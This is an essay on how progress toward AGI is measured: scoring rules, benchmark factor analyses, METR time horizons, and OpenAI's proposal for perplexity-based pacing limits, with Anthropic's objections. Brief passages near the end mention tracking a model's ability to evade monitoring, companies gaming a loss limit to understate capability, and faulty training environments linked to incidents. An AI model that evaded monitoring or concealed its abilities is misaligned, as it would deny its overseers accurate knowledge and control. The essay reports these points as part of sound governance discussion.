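| Tests passed, with a pass mark of 50 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | B |

The geometric mean of three scores is the cube root of their product. For system B, this is the cube root of 90 × 20 × 10 = 18,000, or about 26. An ordinary average lets a strength make up fully for a weakness, but a geometric mean drops sharply if any score is very low. Counting passes, roughly as Adams and colleagues' scale does, favours a system that concentrates on a few areas.

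Hendrycks and colleagues use the ordinary average but warn that it could mislead, because a system could score 90 percent without being able to store any new memories. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to equal weights for the same reason. A system that scores 90 percent on speed gets nine points toward AGI, even if it forgets everything between sessions.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, shows how much the rule matters for GPT-5. Fourati used slightly different domain scores, with an ordinary average of 58, and got a geometric mean of only 16. One of the scores was zero, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced it with a tiny positive number. That number is arbitrary, and making it a thousand times larger would double the result to about 32.

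Fourati proposes averaging over a range of means, from the ordinary mean to one that penalizes weaknesses even more than the geometric mean does. This gives GPT-4 a score of 7 percent and GPT-5 a score of 24 percent. Fourati cites GPT-5's results on version 2 of ARC, which were between 10 and 18 percent at the time, as some support. That is weak evidence, because the two scales have no common unit. Within a year, the best models scored over 90 percent on that version of ARC.

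The scoring rule can also make progress look sudden. Suppose GPT-5's successor improved only at storing long-term memories, from 0 to 30 percent. Based on the published scores, its ordinary average would rise from 57 to 60, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 54. The change in the geometric mean would look like the jump that Goertzel predicted, even though the ordinary average would suggest a minor update.

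The choice between the rules depends on how well strengths can make up for weaknesses. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how developers work around a model's poor memory by giving it a huge amount of text to consult at once, and reduce invented facts by letting it search the web. They call these workarounds "capability contortions" and expect the first to fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. That may be right, but people also use notebooks and search engines to make up for the limits of their memory.

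The case of Henry Molaison shows why neither mean is obviously correct. After brain surgery in 1953, he could no longer form lasting memories of events. He still scored above average on IQ tests, but he needed other people to look after him for the rest of his life. An ordinary average over ten abilities would fall only slightly because of his disability, while a geometric mean would be close to zero. A better rule would have to specify how memory contributes to the other abilities, which requires a theory of intelligence. Choosing how to weight different environments in Legg and Hutter's formula raised a similar problem.

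### Comparing a profile with people

Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* does without a total. It lists eight basic abilities:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text or actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

Two further abilities, problem solving and social cognition, combine the others.

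DeepMind would test a system in three steps. First, the system does a wide range of secret tasks, with several formats for each ability, and an outside party checks the tasks and the results. Next, a large and representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education does the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Finally, researchers work out what percentage of these people the system beats at each ability. A system might beat 95 percent of people at reasoning but only 20 percent at learning.

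This comparison is easier to interpret than a percentage of AGI, because it shows exactly whom the system outperformed. But the standard is stricter than it sounds. According to DeepMind, a system that falls below the human median in even one ability has significant weaknesses, and by that standard so does almost everybody. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, which is roughly what psychologists find between tests in people, about one person in eleven would be.

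The framework doesn't exclude a big switch statement. DeepMind would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, and judge it only by what it can do. Its researchers argue that the brain also has specialised modules, and that it is becoming impractical to separate a model from the software around it. They accept the awkward consequence that a model may seem more intelligent in a better harness, as OpenAI's models did on ARC.

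*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* illustrates its method with three hypothetical systems and gives no results for real ones. When DeepMind announced the paper in March 2026, it said that the gaps in testing were largest for five abilities, half of those in the profile: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. It launched a $200,000 contest on the website Kaggle to create tests for those five, with results due on June 1.

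### Do models' scores rise and fall together?

A set of tests could show more than its individual results if success on some of the tests predicted success on untested tasks, as it does in people. Goertzel said in 2011 that this wasn't true of AI programs, and he was right at the time. Researchers have since been able to check this on hundreds of language models.

Researchers use factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory. They give the same tests to many people, or many models, and calculate the correlation between scores on each pair of tests. They then look for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations. If one factor explains half of the variance, half of the variation in scores can be attributed to differences in that factor.

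*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed published results from HELM, a large collection of language tasks. Burnell later led the work on DeepMind's framework. For *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models from the Hugging Face website and removed near-copies, leaving 591. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) includes a similar analysis of ten widely used benchmarks. The table also draws on *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which reviews the two 2023 studies.

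| Study | Sample | Tests | Average correlation | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical studies of people | People | Varied | 0.45 to 0.50 | One general factor, 40 to 50% |
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models | 27 | 0.56 | Three factors: 33%, 31% and 17% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models | 12 | 0.73 | One general factor, 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* | 156 models | 10 | Not given | One factor, 75% |

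Language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, at least as reliably as people do. Burnell and colleagues found three related abilities, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting the next word. Their statistical model fitted the data poorly, as one would expect with only 29 language models, and nine of the 29 were versions of GPT-3. The larger studies found a single dominant factor, but they used fewer tests, and perhaps more similar ones.

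It doesn't follow that language models have general intelligence in the human sense. Large supermarkets stock more kinds of both cheese and shampoo than small ones. Across a thousand supermarkets, the number of cheeses would predict the number of shampoos very well, and a factor analysis would find a strong general factor. That factor would be the size of the supermarket, and stocking more cheese would not improve the choice of shampoo.

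Something similar may be true of language models. Their developers use much the same training methods and the same kinds of web pages, books and code, and differ mainly in how much data and computing power they use. A model with more of both will know more chemistry and more law, so its scores in the two subjects will rise together even if nothing inside the model connects them. In Burnell and colleagues' data, larger models were better at all three abilities, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.70.

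In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters explained only about a quarter of the variance in the general factor. The training method also matters. Burnell and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting the next word. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or mainly achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

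Goertzel's claim is compatible with these results because they concern different groups of machines. If we added Deep Blue and a few hundred other narrow programs to the sample, the correlations would shrink. A high score predicts other abilities only if we know that the system is a language model trained in the usual way. If a developer trains a model specifically for the tests, its score no longer predicts its other abilities. We therefore need to know how a system was built to make the prediction, which a theory-independent measure was supposed to make unnecessary.

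The general factor also can't show how close models are to AGI. It describes differences between models, so an ability that every model lacks has no effect on it. If all 591 models had scored zero at storing long-term memories, there would have been no differences to analyse, and the factor would have looked just as strong. Researchers have also found similar factors in dogs and orangutans.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, uses the pattern in a capability index that combines many benchmarks into one number for each model. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162. The uncertainty range for Claude Fable 5 is about 159 to 165, almost the same as for GPT-5.5 Pro, released two months earlier. The index is good evidence that models improved over the year, but it doesn't show whether Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.5 Pro is better. No score on the index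 is defined as AGI, so nobody can use it to work out how far models still have to go.

### Whether the tests measure what their names suggest

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A combined score inherits the faults of its parts, so an average of ten abilities means little if the reasoning test actually measures memory.

It can be unclear which ability a benchmark measures, as with the popular benchmark HellaSwag. A typical question describes a woman with a bucket and a dog that is running around to avoid a bath, and asks which of four continuations is the most plausible. Ilić and Gignac counted HellaSwag as a test of fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. Burnell and colleagues classified it as a test of knowledge, but in their analysis it grouped with tests of reading comprehension. All three labels are reasonable, since a model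 could work out what the dog will do or could have read many similar stories. The choice of label changes the resulting profile of a model's strengths.

Some tests made for people are also less informative when given to computers. Psychologists ask people to repeat lists of digits because human short-term memory is small, and its size affects many other kinds of thinking. Storing a list of digits is trivial for a computer. GPT-4 already had full marks for working memory with text, so GPT-5 could not score higher, although it handles long documents much better. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this improvement shows up under reading instead.

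*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* treats the strong general factor as a warning. If ten benchmarks with different names rank models in nearly the same order, they may all be measuring the same thing. Adding another like them would make the set look broader without testing anything new. DeepMind's plan to use separate tasks for each ability is a sensible response, but someone will have to check that the tasks separate the abilities in machines as well as in people.

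### Right once and right every time

Most combined scores also don't show how reliable a system is. Reynolds complains that Hendrycks and colleagues' method tests each system only once, and DeepMind's researchers warn that a model can give very different results when it repeats the same task.

Small error rates add up over a long job. If a model has a 97 percent chance of getting each step right, and its errors are independent, it will complete twenty steps without a mistake only 54 percent of the time. People make careless mistakes too, so a fair comparison would test people more than once as well.

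Reliability matters a great deal to anyone handing work over to a machine. If an assistant reads 97 of 100 invoices correctly but can't identify the three it got wrong, someone still has to check all 100.

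## Measures that rise gradually: task length and prediction error

A system that makes fewer mistakes can complete longer jobs, so researchers can measure its progress by the length of the jobs it completes. They can track a number that rises or falls over the years without setting a pass mark, much as a doctor tracks a child's height without deciding which height counts as halfway to adulthood.

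Goertzel conceded in 2011 that a team can measure its progress in a way that makes sense to anyone who already trusts its approach. For example, the OpenCog team could count how many of its planned processes worked together, but the count would mean little to someone who thought OpenCog was a mistake.

All measurement depends on some theory, however, and this is often harmless. Daniel Fahrenheit was making reliable mercury thermometers in the 1710s, more than a century before physicists had a good theory of heat. Users only had to assume that mercury expands fairly evenly as it warms. They could accept this whatever they thought heat was, and they could check it by comparing the readings with those of alcohol thermometers. A measure's dependence on theory is a problem mainly when its users have to assume a lot or can't check their assumptions.

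### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced its measure of task length in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task it has a 50 percent chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take a person an hour, its horizon is one hour, even if the model needs only two minutes.

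METR combined three sets of software and research tasks, which took people between one second and 16 hours, and timed people with relevant expertise as they worked. It then ran each model about eight times on each task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and fitted a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write such a curve is

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

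where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For a model with a horizon of four hours and b equal to 1, the curve gives these values:

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 94% |
| 1 hour | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 20% |
| 64 hours | 6% |

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also reports an 80 percent horizon, which would be one hour for this model. An employer who can't easily check a model's work should care more about that figure, or a stricter one.

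Treating the time horizon as a measure of progress assumes that tasks that take people longer are generally harder for machines. Researchers with very different theories of intelligence can accept this assumption for software tasks, and they can test it by checking whether models fail more often as tasks get longer. In this respect, the time horizon comes closer than most measures to what Goertzel and Wigmore wanted. But the assumption fails badly outside a suitable set of tasks. For example, a pocket calculator can instantly do a multiplication that would take a person all day.

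### From two hours to a working week

METR's original paper put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the leading models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks, and most results fell within the old margins of error. According to a forum post also called *METR Time Horizons*, the revised figures imply that horizons had been growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes, took up a large share of developers' computing budgets.

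Growth had not slowed by November 2026. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold a year.

| Model | Released | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 110 minutes |
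| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a working week |

The two Claude figures come from Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon grew 22-fold in the 17 months between o3 and Astra. Even Cotra, who works at METR, had expected less, predicting in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one in five chance that it would exceed 40 hours.

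### Why long tasks are hard to measure

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra gives several reasons for this wide range. METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and it had often guessed how long they would take a person. The model also succeeded at so many of the tasks that it was hard to tell apart from a slightly better one.

Adding longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. METR would have to pay for 6,000 hours of expert work, or about three working years, to time three people on each of 50 week-long tasks. With horizons doubling every 3.6 months, the tasks might be too short to measure new models by the time the experts finished. In November 2026, METR added much longer tasks, using estimates of how long people would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,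 2026) concluded that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

The human times are uncertain even for shorter tasks. METR uses the average time of the people who succeeded, so if three people finish a task in two hours and seven give up, it counts as a two-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

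The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If the recorded human time for every task is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, but the proportional growth from one model to the next stays the same. The doubling time could still be wrong if the error varies with task length. For instance, METR may have recruited stronger people for its harder tasks, which would make the longest tasks look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test this.

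The scale may also be uneven. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty did rise fairly steadily over most of the range, but tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly harder for the systems than tasks that took two minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models whose horizons were passing through this range would have seemed to improve faster even if their rate of improvement hadn't changed. The horizons of 2026 models are far above this range, so the effect can't explain their growth.

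The Effective Altruism Forum post *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* makes a broader objection to graphs of AI progress. A higher score suggests that one model is better than another, but it doesn't show how much better, because a small rise in score could go with a huge gain in ability or almost none. Fithian's result suggests that measuring tasks in hours only partly avoids this problem, because an hour of human time is a definite quantity but not a fixed amount of difficulty for a machine.

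### Work that nobody can check automatically

METR's original tasks all involved software engineering or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls this an important limitation and tries the method on other kinds of work, including driving and computer use, though the data for these are less reliable.

As with proofs, developers can check software automatically and train models on the results. They can't do this for the choice of a research question, where a mistake may not show for years. METR's November update therefore included some tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, reports that models designed new tests for AI systems and that METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people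 at grading philosophical arguments.

Designing a test for AI would take a person days, not years, so the length of the task was probably not why the models failed. A model with a horizon of one working week on software could have a much shorter one, or none worth measuring, on work that needs good judgement.

### OpenAI's research tasks

OpenAI's figures on its own researchers' work show a similar trend. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, estimates that in October OpenAI's agents completed 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks they were given without help, up from 23 percent in March. Task length here is the time a person would need.

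A success rate of 46 percent means a horizon slightly shorter than the tasks themselves, perhaps two and a half hours. This is about a sixteenth of the working week reported for Astra on METR's tasks. Part of the gap may come from how people estimated the time a human would need. Tasks inside a company also depend on unwritten knowledge about its code and plans, whereas a test usually has to include everything the test taker needs to know. OpenAI's figure is more useful for deciding what to delegate.

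The two measures agree much better about growth. If the tasks took three hours on average, and success fell with length as in the four-hour example above, a rise in the success rate from 23 to 46 percent in seven months would mean that the horizon grew from about 54 minutes to about two and a half hours. That is a doubling roughly every four and a half months, compared with METR's figure of 3.6 months. The calculation is rough, but it fits ErnestScribbler's finding that the rate of growth is more reliable than the horizon itself.

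OpenAI's overall success rate also depends on which tasks its researchers give the agents. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. If three quarters of the tasks were monitoring and the rest were writing that code, the average would be about 66 percent. With the proportions reversed, it would be about 39 percent, even though the agents would be just as capable. Researchers who come to trust their agents will probably give them harder tasks, which would make progress look slower than it is.

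Nobody has said which time horizon would amount to AGI. A 40-hour horizon would grow to a working year in about 20 months if it doubled every 3.6 months, but a year at most jobs consists of many shorter tasks, and few people could complete a single year-long task without help. The time horizon is a good way to compare this year's models with last year's, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the way to AGI they have come.

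### Prediction as compression

Prediction error is an older candidate for a gradual measure. A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next. Perplexity is one divided by the average probability it gave to the words that did come next. If that average is one in four, the perplexity is 4, and the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

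The average here is a geometric mean. If the model gives one word a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8, the product is 1/16, its square root is 1/4, and the perplexity is again 4. In practice, models predict tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

A good predictor can also compress text by giving likely words short codes and unlikely words long ones. In the best possible code, a word with a probability of 1/2 takes one bit and a word with a probability of 1/8 takes three, so the two words in the example take four bits. At a perplexity of 4, a text of 1,000 words takes about 2,000 bits, and halving the perplexity saves one bit per word. Anyone with the same model can recover the text from the code.

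Marcus Hutter, who devised the universal intelligence formula with Legg, has offered a prize since 2006 for compressing a large extract from the English Wikipedia. The idea is that a program needs grammar, facts and some reasoning to predict how an encyclopedia article continues. Entrants have to include the size of the decompression program in their total, so they can't win by hiding the text inside it.

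Josh Jordan, a commenter under the 2011 post, asked why the Hutter Prize, a compression contest, couldn't serve as a measure of progress toward AGI that nobody could game. Goertzel replied that the best way to make small gains was to adjust existing compression programs, which would not bring AGI much closer. A humanlike mind connected to a compressor would probably do very well, but he saw no way to use the contest to judge the systems in between. He argued that moderate progress on the prize could be gamed, dramatic progress was extremely hard, and intermediate progress might not be possible. He thought the same might be true of the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest.

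The contest's early results support him. The winning entry shrank from about 17 million bytes in 2006 to about 16 million in 2009, but the programs that achieved this were still only compressors.

Large language models later filled the gap in the middle by making intermediate progress at prediction. Their developers trained them to predict text, and as their predictions improved, the models also became able to translate, write programs and answer questions. The Hutter Prize's rule about size prevented this progress from showing in its results, because a model with 175 billion parameters takes up hundreds of times as much space as the text that entrants now have to compress. Researchers who measure perplexity ignore the model's size and instead guard against memorising by testing it on text that they kept out of its training.

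### Franz's test for compressors

Franz wanted a measure that narrow programs could not satisfy. The proposal in *Artificial general intelligence through recursive data compression and grounded reasoning* is to begin with everything simple. An examiner runs every program up to a certain length, stops those that take too long, and records what the others print. The system under test then receives each printed string and looks for a short program that produces it. Its score for a string is

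(length of string − length of program found) ÷ (length of string − length of best program)

If a string is 100 bits long and the best program for it has 20 bits, a system that finds a 40-bit program scores 60/80, or 0.75. When the average score over all the strings approaches 1, the examiner allows slightly longer programs and starts again.

Franz's test requires a system to solve simple problems of every kind, unlike existing AI programs, which solved fairly complex problems of a few kinds. Franz argued that Dreyfus's complaint about climbing trees to reach the moon therefore doesn't apply to this measure, because a method that works on all simple strings is general from the start.

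However, the number of possible programs doubles with each extra bit. There are about a million programs of 20 bits and about a trillion of 40, so the examiner soon has to stop. Franz admitted that this was a serious objection but thought the simple strings could still put developers on the right track. A system could also game the test by trying every program, as the examiner does to find the best ones, and earn full marks without any intelligence. To prevent this, the score would have to take account of how much computation the system used.

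Language models developed in nearly the opposite way. Their developers trained them on the very complex text that people write, and never required them to compress every simple string. This gave the models much broader abilities than any earlier compressor had, but not the guarantee of generality that Franz wanted.

### OpenAI's proposed yardstick

On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed using prediction error to compare AI developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that a model's intelligence comes mostly from training a compressor on a very large amount of data, and that the many other techniques mainly harness that intelligence. Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross each one until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.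 A week later, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up.

Pachocki published the logarithm of perplexity, which developers usually call loss, for OpenAI's own models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to about 2.1. The values are low partly because the test text comes from OpenAI's own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose.

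*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI, worries that this bend could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI admits that its test text is short, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o it changed how its models divide text into tokens.

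Even if the bend is real, the flat part of the graph shows the limits of loss as a measure. GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had nearly the same loss as GPT-4, from early 2023. Yet GPT-5, which came between them, scored more than twice as high as GPT-4 on the ten abilities in *A Definition of AGI*. METR's doubling time also hardly changed when loss began to fall faster. Loss alone would therefore suggest that progress was slow until early 2026 and then very rapid, even though task length grew quickly and fairly steadily throughout. Both measures change smoothly, but people still need a theory of what matters to decide which one to trust.

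### Anthropic's objections

A model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. In the second stage, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave well. Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calling loss an excellent research tool but objecting that it leaves out this second stage.

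Kaplan compared loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall ability. These are the figures in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese report on the dispute:

| Model | Loss before the second stage | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 scored higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Each company measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses are falling but not the losses themselves.

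Kaplan's figures show convincingly that loss is not a complete measure of ability. They are less helpful as a replacement for loss, because the index is a combined score and has the usual problems of combined scores.

Kaplan also argued that developers could game a limit on loss while giving up almost nothing. A company near the limit would want its model to look worse than it is, whereas gaming usually makes a system look better. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z gives every word containing it a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily catch that trick, but might find it hard to tell whether an unusual choice of training data or tokens was gaming or ordinary research.

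The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. According to the Chinese report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic trains its models in thousands of practice environments and has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would track loss together with a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

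Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated how fast models would still improve under a limit on loss. Open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improved about 52 percent as fast as the best such models overall (error range 35 to 75 percent). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, a limit would at most roughly halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, since companies would have more reason to look for improvements elsewhere. Larsen and colleagues expect that better second-stage training alone might produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they still favour a limit as one part of a larger agreement.

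Another weakness of perplexity as a measure of the distance to AGI, which Pachocki himself raised, is that nobody knows how low it can go. Some text, such as the result of a coin toss, is impossible to predict, and it is unclear how much of the remaining error comes from such text. Human performance isn't the limit either. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models were already better than people at predicting the next token.

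### A measure with a known end point

Fermi's team could follow its reactor toward the critical point because physicists knew which number to watch. In a pile of uranium and graphite, each generation of neutrons is k times as large as the one before. If k is less than 1, every chain of reactions dies out, and once k reaches 1 the reaction sustains itself. Below that point, each neutron from an outside source leads on average to a total of

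1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

neutrons, counting the first. The total is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. Someone who plotted only the number of neutrons would see it shoot up near the end. But one divided by the total is 1 − k, which falls smoothly to zero, so the physicists could plot it as the pile grew and extend the line to find where the reaction would start.

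An incomplete theory was enough for them. They knew beforehand that the critical value of k was 1 and how their neutron counts depended on k. They could not calculate k exactly for the materials they had, so they measured it as they built.

AI researchers have part of this. Scaling laws, formulas fitted to earlier training runs, let developers forecast a larger model's loss from its size, training data and training compute. Researchers lack a critical value and a reliable way to predict abilities from loss, some of which appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

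Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, which would be something like a critical range. He thinks another burst of advances in pretraining could come as soon as 2027. To test whether loss can serve as a gauge, as k did, researchers would have to write down which abilities they expect in that range before any model reaches it.
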